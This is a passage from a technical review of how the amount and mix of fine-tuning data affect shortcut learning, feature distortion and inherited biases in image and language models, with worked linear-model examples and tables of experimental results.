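For example, suppose pretraining left a weight of 4 on the shortcut and 1 on the target feature, and fine-tuning is in the lazy regime, with the penalty β²/|β_pre|. Both features equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other throughout the fine-tuning data, so the network fits every example if its two new weights add up to 1. The penalty is lowest when the shortcut's weight is 0.8 and the target's is 0.2, the same 4 to 1 ratio as after pretraining.

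All ambiguous examples give the same equation, so adding more of them doesn't change how the weight is split between the features. On a counterexample, where the features have opposite signs, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when it should be +1. Adding one noiseless counterexample to the training data gives a second equation, in which the target weight minus the shortcut weight equals 1. The only solution to both equations is a target weight of 1 and a shortcut weight of 0, however strongly pretraining favoured the shortcut.

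Training ends there, but it may take a long time. If one example in 1,000 is a counterexample, the network learns to fit the ambiguous examples about 1,600 times faster than it corrects the split between the features. If training stops early, the weights are still close to 0.8 and 0.2. The number of passes over the data therefore matters, which it does not for the ideal learner, and the share of counterexamples matters as well as their number. This slow correction may help explain BERT's improvement on HANS.

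The example is unrealistic in giving the network only two features. A real counterexample also has details of its own, such as an unusual word or a particular patch of sky, and a network can fit the example by memorising those. Suppose each counterexample has 16 unique details, each with a pretrained weight of 1. Minimising the same penalty then gives these results:

| Counterexamples in training | Shortcut weight | Target weight | Output on a new counterexample (should be 1) |
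|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The network fits its training data perfectly in every row. With one counterexample, it memorises that example and still gets new counterexamples wrong. As distinct counterexamples accumulate, memorising them gets harder and relying on the target feature becomes the easier option. The exact numbers depend on the invented weights, but the mechanism could help explain the image network's low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

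The result also depends on resetting the output to zero. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses networks that keep their pretrained answers when fine-tuning begins. In these networks, an inherited feature carries no penalty as long as its weight keeps the same sign, whatever the weight's size, while a new feature carries the usual penalty. With enough examples and a strong enough signal, training keeps the correct inherited features, reverses those with the wrong sign and finds the missing ones before it adds any new false ones. But an inherited shortcut also carries no penalty if its sign is unchanged, and according to the paper, such false features need separate treatment.

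### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how more fine-tuning can damage good features, whereas in the cases so far it has either helped or made no difference. The paper compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which here means training only a new output layer, or head, on top of the frozen network.

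Their theory uses a two-layer linear network, in which the first layer turns the input into features and the head turns the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning changes the first layer only in directions that occur in the training inputs, because the gradient is zero in every other direction. The head adapts to the altered features at the same time. For an input from a direction absent from the training inputs, the first layer still produces the old features, which no longer match the new head.

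In the simplest version of this problem, an input has two coordinates and the correct answer is their sum. Pretraining has found the perfect feature, which weights both coordinates by 1, but every fine-tuning example has a second coordinate of zero. Linear probing trains only the head, raising it from 0 to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning raises the head and the first coordinate's weight together until their product is 1, with the head at about 0.79 and the weight at about 1.27. The second coordinate's weight is still 1, so when the first coordinate is zero, the model outputs about 0.79 times the correct answer.

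Stopping earlier would not help, because the head is even further from 1 at every earlier point. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that when the pretrained features are good enough and the training data leave some directions uncovered, full fine-tuning has out-of-distribution error throughout training. More examples from the same source can fix the problem only if they cover new directions.

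The theory was tested on ten out-of-distribution image datasets, with training sets of about 20,000 to more than a million images. In one test, a model trained to recognise objects in sketches had to recognise them in photographs and paintings.

| Method | Average accuracy on the training distribution | Average accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
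| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing out of distribution only on the two datasets that closely resembled the training data. Even when the researchers chose the learning rate and stopping point by out-of-distribution accuracy, full fine-tuning scored lower than linear probing, 61.3% versus 67.1%. The combined method does well because its head is already close to correct when the other layers start to change. On a dataset of animal photographs, it changed the network's features about one-twentieth as much as full fine-tuning did.

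The direct evidence for distortion is weaker than the accuracy results. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for the others. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and the features of unfamiliar images clearly did not stay fixed. Out-of-distribution accuracy is also only an indirect sign of which features a model relies on. The theory offers a reason why fitting one dataset more closely can weaken a feature that was sound before fine-tuning.

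### Features missing from the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also fail to remove a bad feature. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, consider a model that has learned to recognise cigarette lighters partly by their flames. A developer might try to correct it by fine-tuning on images without flames. In a linear model, this leaves the weight on the flame feature unchanged, however many examples or passes the developer uses, because the update to each weight is proportional to the value of its feature, and the flame feature is zero in every example.

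The shortcut disappears if the training data include flames but break their association with lighters. Xue and colleagues do this by blending images of lit lighters into images from every other class. They prove that the flame weight in the linear model then shrinks to zero as training continues.

They also tested both approaches on ResNet-50, a standard image network, which they fine-tuned for five passes over the training data. A second test used Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed that the network had learned to associate with collars.

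| Training | Lighter, no flame | Lighter with flame | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback with collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9% | 76.9% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| Shortcut left out of the data | 26.4% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 66.8% |
| Shortcut blended into other classes | 30.3% | 61.2% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

The ridgeback results fit the theory well, since leaving collars out of the data hardly changed the 43-point accuracy gap between dogs with and without them. The lighter results do not fit. Leaving out flames narrowed the gap from 63 points to 17, although most of the change came from worse accuracy on lit lighters. The filter for flames was imperfect, which may account for some of this. Blending gave the best accuracy on unlit lighters but left a 31-point gap, so it is not clear that it reduced reliance on flames more than leaving out flames did.

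*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this lemma to argue that a fine-tuned model can combine shortcuts from pretraining and fine-tuning. Suppose a pretrained model uses backgrounds to recognise animals, and a developer fine-tunes it on photographs in which most of the ducks are white. The model may learn to use white as a cue for ducks while still relying on the background. A model trained from scratch on the same photographs would not inherit the background shortcut, and a frozen pretrained model with a new head might rely less on the colour.

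Roh and colleagues' clearest example is predicting product ratings of one to five stars. They fine-tuned a T5 language model on old book reviews and tested it on other products, such as watches and toys. The fully fine-tuned model had a lower error on books than either a linear probe or the same network trained from scratch, but on the other products its typical error was 2.03 stars, compared with 1.76 for the probe and 1.49 for the network trained from scratch. The pattern was much weaker elsewhere. All three models did about equally well on newer book reviews, and full fine-tuning beat training from scratch on new film genres. Roh and colleagues did not identify which features caused the errors, so their results are consistent with combined shortcuts but do not demonstrate them.

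### What the linear models leave out

In a diagonal linear network, each feature has its own weights, so changing the weights for one feature has no direct effect on another. Deep networks use the same weights for many features. An update from a picture of an unlit lighter can therefore change how the network responds to flames. This is one possible reason the flame shortcut weakened without any flames in the data.

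Linear models also cannot build features out of simpler ones, whereas a network has to work out the subject of a verb from the words and their order. The theory can express a preference for one existing feature over another, but it has no equivalent of the hard number-sequence rules that a network can learn in isolation but may fail to learn when a shortcut is available.

Some of the work extends to networks with ReLU units, which are nonlinear because they output zero for negative inputs. Lippl and Lindsey found that such a network can adapt an old feature into a similar new one during fine-tuning, provided the new task needs the new feature at a comparable strength. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) tests networks on a task that combines ten pretrained features with one new one. Full fine-tuning distorted the old features, and linear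 probing followed by full fine-tuning distorted them less. Training at two different speeds, or penalising movement away from the pretrained weights, let the network learn the new feature with little distortion. Good performance took more examples and more passes when the weights came from actual pretraining instead of being idealised.

The mathematics also assumes squared error, tiny training steps and, in most cases, training until the error reaches zero. Developers usually fine-tune language models with a different loss function and often stop after a few passes through the data. The two-feature example suggests that stopping early could matter a great deal when counterexamples are rare.

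Tests on deeper networks support parts of the theory. Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image network on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned it to distinguish the remaining two. As predicted, it usually generalised better when its early layers had started with smaller weights, although the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. They did not control how many features the two tasks shared. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking all the weights after pretraining improved a similar network but made a vision transformer worse. Their measurements suggest that the transformer was already selecting a subset of its old features, but their theory of shallow networks cannot explain why the two designs differ.

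## When does more fine-tuning push a model towards shortcuts?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a task and a shortcut at the same time. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) found in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* that as they gave a language model more training examples, its accuracy rose on ordinary test data but fell on challenge sets.

### From 0 to 512 examples

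To test the model before any fine-tuning, Utama and colleagues turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a format like the one used in pretraining. For example, one HANS pair becomes "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." The model's probabilities for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in the blank are used as its probabilities for the three MNLI labels. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights without adding an output layer, so they could compare the same classifier at every training size, including zero.

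The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label, with five random samples at each size. Besides MNLI, they used SNLI, another inference dataset, and Quora Question Pairs, which tests whether a model can spot duplicate questions. The challenge set for SNLI, the Scramble Test, includes pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with "man" and "woman" swapped. PAWS, the challenge set for Quora Question Pairs, makes similar changes to questions, such as swapping the names in "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?"

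| Training | MNLI | HANS | Question pairs | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| The same, with the first 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

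(The two question columns give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The others give accuracy in percent.)

The change was most extreme on the HANS pairs that test lexical overlap. Median accuracy fell below 10% on pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer and reached 100% on pairs where it suggests the right one. Challenge scores also fell in RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT. Three other prompt wordings gave similar results on HANS.

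### Could the untuned model be guessing?

The untuned model might look robust only because it is bad at the task, and the scoring method makes this a serious concern. HANS has only two answers, so Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No" to get the probability of "not implied". A model that couldn't do the task and gave all three words equal probability would therefore always answer "not implied", getting every misleading pair right and every helpful pair wrong.

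Such a model would score only 50% on HANS as a whole, because overlap misleads on exactly half of the pairs. Any classifier that ignores the sentences would score the same. The untuned RoBERTa-large scored 62.6%, so it had some ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, though not much. Fine-tuning reduced its margin over guessing from 12.6 points to 4.8.

The separate results also show that the fine-tuned model answered "implied" for nearly every pair in the lexical overlap set. It scored 84.3% on MNLI, where always answering "implied" would score about 33% because the three labels are about equally common. Its preference for "implied" therefore depended on the overlap.

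The objection is more convincing for weaker models. BERT-base scored 55.9% on HANS before fine-tuning and 50.1% afterwards, so it had little robustness to lose.

### Staying close to the pretrained weights

Utama and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what a network learned earlier. To limit it, they added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

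L = α L_task + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (5,000 in these experiments). α rises during training and passes one half after 60% of the steps, so the penalty matters most early on. The method simplifies elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalizes changes to important weights more heavily but needs samples of the original training data to identify those weights.

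The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, but only about a third of the losses on PAWS and the Scramble Test. It lowered scores on the ordinary tests by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On HANS, it helped most at moderate training sizes, such as 32 examples per label.

Freezing the first 18 layers preserved slightly more accuracy on HANS, but it lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points and worsened the Scramble Test result. Restricting the weights can therefore reduce reliance on overlap, but the effect depends on which changes the restriction prevents. The partial recovery fits the idea that fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge, but it could also occur if the penalty only slowed the learning of the shortcut.

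### Examples or training steps?

With the same number of passes over the data, training on 512 examples per label involves 16 times as many weight updates as training on 32. To separate the effects of more examples and more updates, Utama and colleagues trained on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 passes, and on 512 for one to nine. In both cases, accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs dropped early and then levelled off. At the same number of updates, the model trained on fewer examples did better on HANS. The researchers concluded that the number of examples matters more than the number of updates.

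They suggest that a larger sample contains more pairs that support the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 supporting pairs and 261 contradicting ones in all of MNLI. At that rate, a sample of 1,536 pairs (512 for each of three labels) would contain about eight supporting pairs and one contradicting pair, while a sample of 96 would usually contain no more than one pair of either kind. So few pairs probably cannot explain the whole shift, and the model may also have learned from pairs whose words overlap only partly.

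Extra passes over the full MNLI dataset have the opposite effect. Bandel and colleagues found that extra passes raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading pairs, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training BERT for more than 10 passes significantly improved its HANS results in all settings.

The number of counterexamples could explain the difference. The full dataset has 261, and a network that fits the common cases first may need many passes to learn from the counterexamples. A small sample has about one, which the network can memorise while still relying on the shortcut. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments also differ in model and training format.

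### Repeating the same counterexamples

Extra passes can also do harm when a model sees the same few counterexamples too often. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned an image network to tell whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. Gender is a shortcut because only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in the training set are men.

Blond people make up only 15% of the dataset, and developers often correct this kind of class imbalance. They can show the network photographs of blond people more often (upsampling), give mistakes on those photographs more weight (upweighting), or discard photographs of other people until the classes are the same size (subsetting).

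With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. The same happened with BERT fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, where the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the smallest group. Upsampling shows each blond man nearly six times as often as each person without blond hair, but it adds no new blond men. Once a network has memorised those photographs, further training on them does little to reduce its use of gender. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, the diagonal linear network memorised a counterexample, but this did not help it on new ones.

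Subsetting did not cause this collapse. It raises the share of blond men from 0.9% of the training data to 2.9% without repeating any photograph within a pass. But on Waterbirds, subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy because it discards about 70% of the 184 photographs of landbirds on water. Discarding some of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one worked best on both Waterbirds and the comments, reaching worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%.

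These training runs were unusually long, with about three times the usual number of steps on the celebrity photographs, where well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. Worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence of reliance on gender. The results are therefore a warning about long training on repeated counterexamples, but they don't show that every extra pass strengthens a shortcut.

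### Differences between identical runs

Random variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of more fine-tuning. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%.

On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, average accuracy was 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Accuracy varied more on pairs that swap subject and object, from 0% to 66%. No model got more than 4% right on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

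When single runs have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points from chance alone. For the difference between two five-run averages, it is about 8 points. The decline in the few-shot experiments is still credible because it recurred across three tasks and four models.

The runs may differ because the models learned different solutions to the task. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues compared the BERT models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs with those that relied on overlap. The two groups lay in separate basins, or regions of low training loss. If a model settles into one basin early, a little more training might not move it to the other.

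### Robustness that peaks and fades

Measurements after every pass can reveal changes that a comparison of finished models would miss. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked image networks in this way. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds the level one would expect from its ordinary accuracy:

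effective robustness = acc_out − β(acc_in)

The researchers obtained the function β by fitting a line to the logit-transformed accuracies of many fully trained models. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1, as the out-of-distribution data. The line predicts 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with 90% accuracy on the original test set, and 87.8% for one with 95%.

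Suppose a model scores 90% on the ordinary test and 83% on the newer one, and fine-tuning raises both scores by five points, to 95% and 88%. But its effective robustness falls from 3.5 points to 0.2.

The pretrained networks' effective robustness similarly rose to a peak during fine-tuning and then faded, even as both accuracies continued to rise. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point. Larger and more varied pretraining datasets led to higher peaks. At its peak, one network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every model in the comparison group got wrong.

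By the end of training, the network had lost its advantage on one ImageNet test set but kept some of it on two others, so the amount lost depends on the type of new data.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether forgetting explained the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining dataset, fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photographs into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't help the network retain more effective robustness. Reusing the pretraining labels didn't help either. Harder training examples increased effective robustness but lowered final accuracy.

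Feature distortion cannot fully explain the loss of robustness. CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, has high effective robustness before fine-tuning, but it had none after researchers trained a new output layer on its features. The features were frozen, so the loss must have come from how the new layer used them.

Effective robustness might fade because the model increasingly relies on patterns particular to the fine-tuning dataset. However, effective robustness does not measure which features a model uses, and the experiments did not isolate any such pattern. More fine-tuning still improved these networks' absolute performance on new photographs.

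More recent results also suggest that full fine-tuning does not always harm robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods across six types of training image. Full fine-tuning had the highest out-of-distribution robustness, at 73%, and training only the output layer had the lowest, at 61%. Kumar and colleagues found the reverse order in most of their tests, so neither ranking holds for all models and datasets.

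### Shortcuts without the object

A more direct test is to show a network the shortcut on its own. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) identified 322 shortcuts in ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. For each of 100 of these shortcuts, they collected 75 photographs that show it without the object it usually appears with, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds or graffiti without freight cars.

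For each of the 100 shortcuts, a network's score measures how well its class probability separates these photographs from real members of the class. A score of 1 means every photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than every photograph of an empty feeder, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the average score over the 100 shortcuts for two network designs, including versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes.

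| Network | Trained only on ImageNet | Trained only on ImageNet-21k | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |

Fine-tuning erased 17% of the gain from larger pretraining in ViT-B and 24% in ConvNeXt-L. Neuhaus and colleagues discuss the ViT-B result and conclude that fine-tuning "does not hurt much". That describes the averages fairly, since both fine-tuned networks remained well ahead of those trained only on ImageNet.

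Some of the loss may come from a change in the available labels rather than in the features the model uses. ImageNet-21k has a class for bird feeders, so a network trained on it has a better label than "hummingbird" for an empty feeder. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 ordinary classes removes that label. The comparison also has only two points, before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether reliance on shortcuts keeps growing with more training.

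### Tests on current models

Few tests on current language models both vary the amount of fine-tuning and measure reliance on a known shortcut. Researchers still use HANS, but often with older models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, uses Llama-2-7B, released in 2023.

Other recent experiments show that fine-tuning can teach newer models simple shortcuts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) fine-tuned a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words, using multiple-choice data in which C was the correct option 75% of the time. About 70% of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model.

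The mix of examples matters as well as their number. *Chunky Post-Training* varied how many of the Tülu 3 maths examples contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A model trained without the phrase never used it. How often the other models used it depended on how many training examples contained it and how many similar ones did not.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained this way on a dataset of questions about what other people believe, where a shortcut often leads to the right answer. The logical consistency of the model's reasoning, as scored by another language model, fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 after.

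*Belief-Sim* (2026) found less reliance on shortcuts in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models fine-tuned to predict which people will believe misinformation. Removing a shortcut from the input rarely changed the answer, though it did so somewhat more often after full fine-tuning than after training only the output layer. The largest difference was in Qwen on one dataset, where 11% of answers changed after full fine-tuning and none changed after training only the output layer.

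*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) reports mixed results for medical image models. On a small set of eye images in which disease and age were closely linked, partial fine-tuning left overall performance about the same but made the model rely more on age. On a larger dataset, fine-tuning improved performance, and the gain remained when researchers compared eyes from people of similar ages. The datasets differed both in size and in how strongly age was linked to disease, so the researchers could not tell which difference mattered.

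### Answering questions about a video without the video

The most detailed recent evidence on the amount of fine-tuning comes from models that answer questions about videos. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured how often these models could choose the right answer from the text alone. The questions asked what happened in a short clip, such as whether someone covered or uncovered an object.

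The researchers removed every question that the untuned model answered correctly in three attempts without the video. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA and also tested it on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and differently written questions.

| Test | Training | Accuracy with video | Accuracy from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of question as in training | Before | 49.1% | 19.3% |
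| Same type of question as in training | After | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Before | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | After | 61.1% | 38.3% |

The filter pushed the untuned model's text-only score below the 25.7% expected from guessing, so about six points of the first rise are only a return to chance. The model gained the remaining 24 points by learning clues in the wording of the answers. The researchers could not identify the exact clues, and changing the order of the options during training made almost no difference.

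The shortcut appeared after the first pass through the training data, so stopping early would not have avoided it. It also appeared with only 1,000 training questions and grew as the researchers increased the training set to 57,000. As in the few-shot experiments on HANS, more examples improved the model's performance on the task but also strengthened a shortcut. All seven models that Shin and colleagues tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, gained at least 20 points in text-only accuracy.

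A model that can answer without the video may still use it. On the familiar type of question, the advantage of having the video grew from 30 points to 40, so the model also learned to use the video better. On Perception Test, that advantage shrank from 40 points to 23. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on some other benchmarks, but text-only accuracy rose on all six unfamiliar ones.

Shin and colleagues reduced the shortcut by restricting the weight update, much as the earlier penalty did for word overlap. The penalty discouraged every change to the weights, whereas the new method blocks only changes that affect how the model processes text alone. The researchers gave the untuned model 400 questions without videos and found the main directions in which each layer's input activations lay. These made up about 7% of all directions. If U is a matrix with those directions as its columns, they replaced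 each weight change ΔW with

ΔW(I − UUᵀ)

after every training step. This leaves a layer's response to any input within those directions exactly as it was before fine-tuning.

With this restriction, text-only accuracy rose by 6.0 points instead of 30.5, while accuracy with the video was 89.2%, almost the same as before. On Perception Test, accuracy with the video rose to 64.3%. Blocking the same number of random directions had almost no effect on the shortcut. Applying the restriction only once, after training, removed most of the shortcut but cut accuracy with the video to 82.4%. The model could learn the task without most of the shortcut, as long as the restriction applied throughout training.

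## When does more fine-tuning erase biases inherited from pretraining?

In the few-shot experiments on HANS, fine-tuning strengthened a shortcut that the pretrained model had used much less. A shortcut can also come from pretraining, in which case developers hope that fine-tuning will remove it. To study this, Wang and Russakovsky deliberately pretrained an image network to attend to gender, then measured how much fine-tuning data it took before that pretraining stopped mattering.

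### A network pretrained on gender

They trained a ResNet-50 to classify people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, as men or women. For comparison, they trained three control networks to detect hats, bangs or chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network to detect other attributes and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men. They counted bias as inherited if this difference was larger in the gender-trained network than in the most biased control.

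With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the inherited bias appeared in four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. For the other seven, the gender-trained network was no more biased than the controls.

Two properties, correlation level and salience, helped explain the difference. The correlation level is the share of women among people who have an attribute, so a value far from 50% means gender helps predict the attribute. Salience is how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on photographs in which gender and the attribute always went together, then tested it on all four combinations of the two, as in the earlier grid of Spanish and code.

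They then ran a regression on 22 observations, using each attribute once at its natural correlation level and once at 80%. The effect on inherited bias was 2.19 for correlation level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). Networks inherited more bias when gender predicted the attribute better and when gender was easier to detect than the attribute. Both intervals exclude zero, but they are too wide to give a precise size for either effect.

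### From 16 to 130,000 images

The researchers next varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 16 images to the full set of about 130,000. For earrings, the gender-trained network's bias fell to the control's level at around 512 images. For eyebags, which are harder to detect and more strongly correlated with gender, the bias fell to that level at around 4,096 images.

When data were scarce, a network trained from scratch was less biased than either pretrained network but much less accurate. On the full dataset, all three networks had about the same accuracy and bias. More data erased the effect of the pretraining, but not necessarily the bias itself, since CelebA's own labels correlate with gender.

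More data did not always have this effect. Wang and Russakovsky also tested photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, selecting ones in which the objects strongly predicted a person's gender. The difference in bias between the gender-trained network and a control grew when they increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 images to 10,000. They suggest that gender was so useful for predicting the objects that the network kept relying on it. When they instead blurred the objects to make them harder to detect, the difference shrank with more data.

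### Changing the mix

Wang and Russakovsky reduced bias by slightly changing the composition of the fine-tuning data, without adding more of it. They used 1,024 images to fine-tune MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabelled images. Women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in the test set, and the researchers raised that share in the training data, either by collecting different photographs or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones.

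| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, different photographs | Bias, different photographs | AUC, reweighting | Bias, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

(AUC is the probability that the network gives a random face with eyebags a higher score than a random face without them. Bias is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.)

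Raising the share to 30% with different photographs cut the bias by about 41% without lowering AUC, while reweighting cut it by about a quarter. With only 128 images, the mix had to change more to reduce the bias. MoCo's bias came partly from the fine-tuning data, so these results show that a better mix can offset an inherited bias, but not that it removes gender information from the network.

A similar change helped when pretraining had left out some kinds of examples. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 128 photographs of household objects and tested it on Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. Increasing the share of fine-tuning photographs from Dollar Street from a tenth to a fifth, or about 13 more photographs, raised accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. A network pretrained on more geographically diverse images reached only 13.1% when a tenth of its fine-tuning photographs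 came from Dollar Street.

### Biases that survive clean fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that fine-tuning often fails to remove a bias learned in pretraining, even when the fine-tuning data does not contain that bias. In their first experiment, they pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, pretrained a network on the altered dataset and fine-tuned it on other datasets without the square. Adding the square to test images still caused more errors in this network than in one pretrained on the original photographs. The effect was weaker when they fine-tuned all the layers than when they fine-tuned only the last one.

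They then added the square at random to fine-tuning images of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the shortcut when all the layers could change, but not when most of them were frozen.

Wang and Russakovsky think frozen layers probably explain why Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion from theirs. That fits the last result, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because other biases survived when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the full network. For example, networks pretrained on ImageNet associate a chain-like pattern with fences and a yellow circle with tennis balls. CIFAR-10 includes neither class, but after the networks were fine-tuned on its 50,000 training photographs, adding either pattern to an image still shifted their predictions towards particular classes. The patterns did not have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

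Another experiment used a network pretrained on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After fine-tuning on 485 photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people, the network was still highly sensitive to people. In both cases the relevant feature was missing from the fine-tuning data, and in a linear model, training on such data cannot change the weight on that feature.

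A third experiment is harder to reconcile with Wang and Russakovsky's results. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to distinguish old faces from young ones, using data in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. Even when all layers were trainable, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data.

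One possible reason is that both stages used the same task. The network may have learned a single feature that mixed age with gender, and fine-tuning could reuse it without separating the two. Wang and Russakovsky's network, in contrast, had learned gender separately. Gender may also be easier to detect than age, which would slow the correction. Neither study tested these explanations.

### Where the fine-tuning data reach

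Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a result that helps explain why some inherited biases fade and others remain. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they show that fine-tuning ends with the weights

ŵ = w\*_ref + proj(w_init)

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the pretrained weights that lies in directions absent from those data. At the end of training, pretraining therefore affects only how the classifier treats inputs unlike those it was fine-tuned on. The theorem assumes that the data do not allow a perfect fit, and it does not cover how long training takes.

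They tested the same idea in deep networks by tinting ImageNet photographs. When the tint predicted the class during fine-tuning but not during testing, pretrained networks were hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. When tints appeared only in testing, the pretrained networks were substantially more robust. Pretraining helped with unfamiliar images but did not stop the networks from learning a shortcut in the fine-tuning data.

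### One shortcut for another

Pretraining can also change which shortcuts a network learns from the same fine-tuning data. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds after ImageNet pretraining with networks trained on Waterbirds alone. The pretrained networks had an average accuracy of 89.1%, and the others 63.9%.

The method first trains many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training photograph affects the prediction for each test photograph. It then finds groups of test photographs for which the two kinds of network depend on different training photographs. A person inspects each group, guesses which feature its members share, and tests the guess by adding that feature to other photographs.

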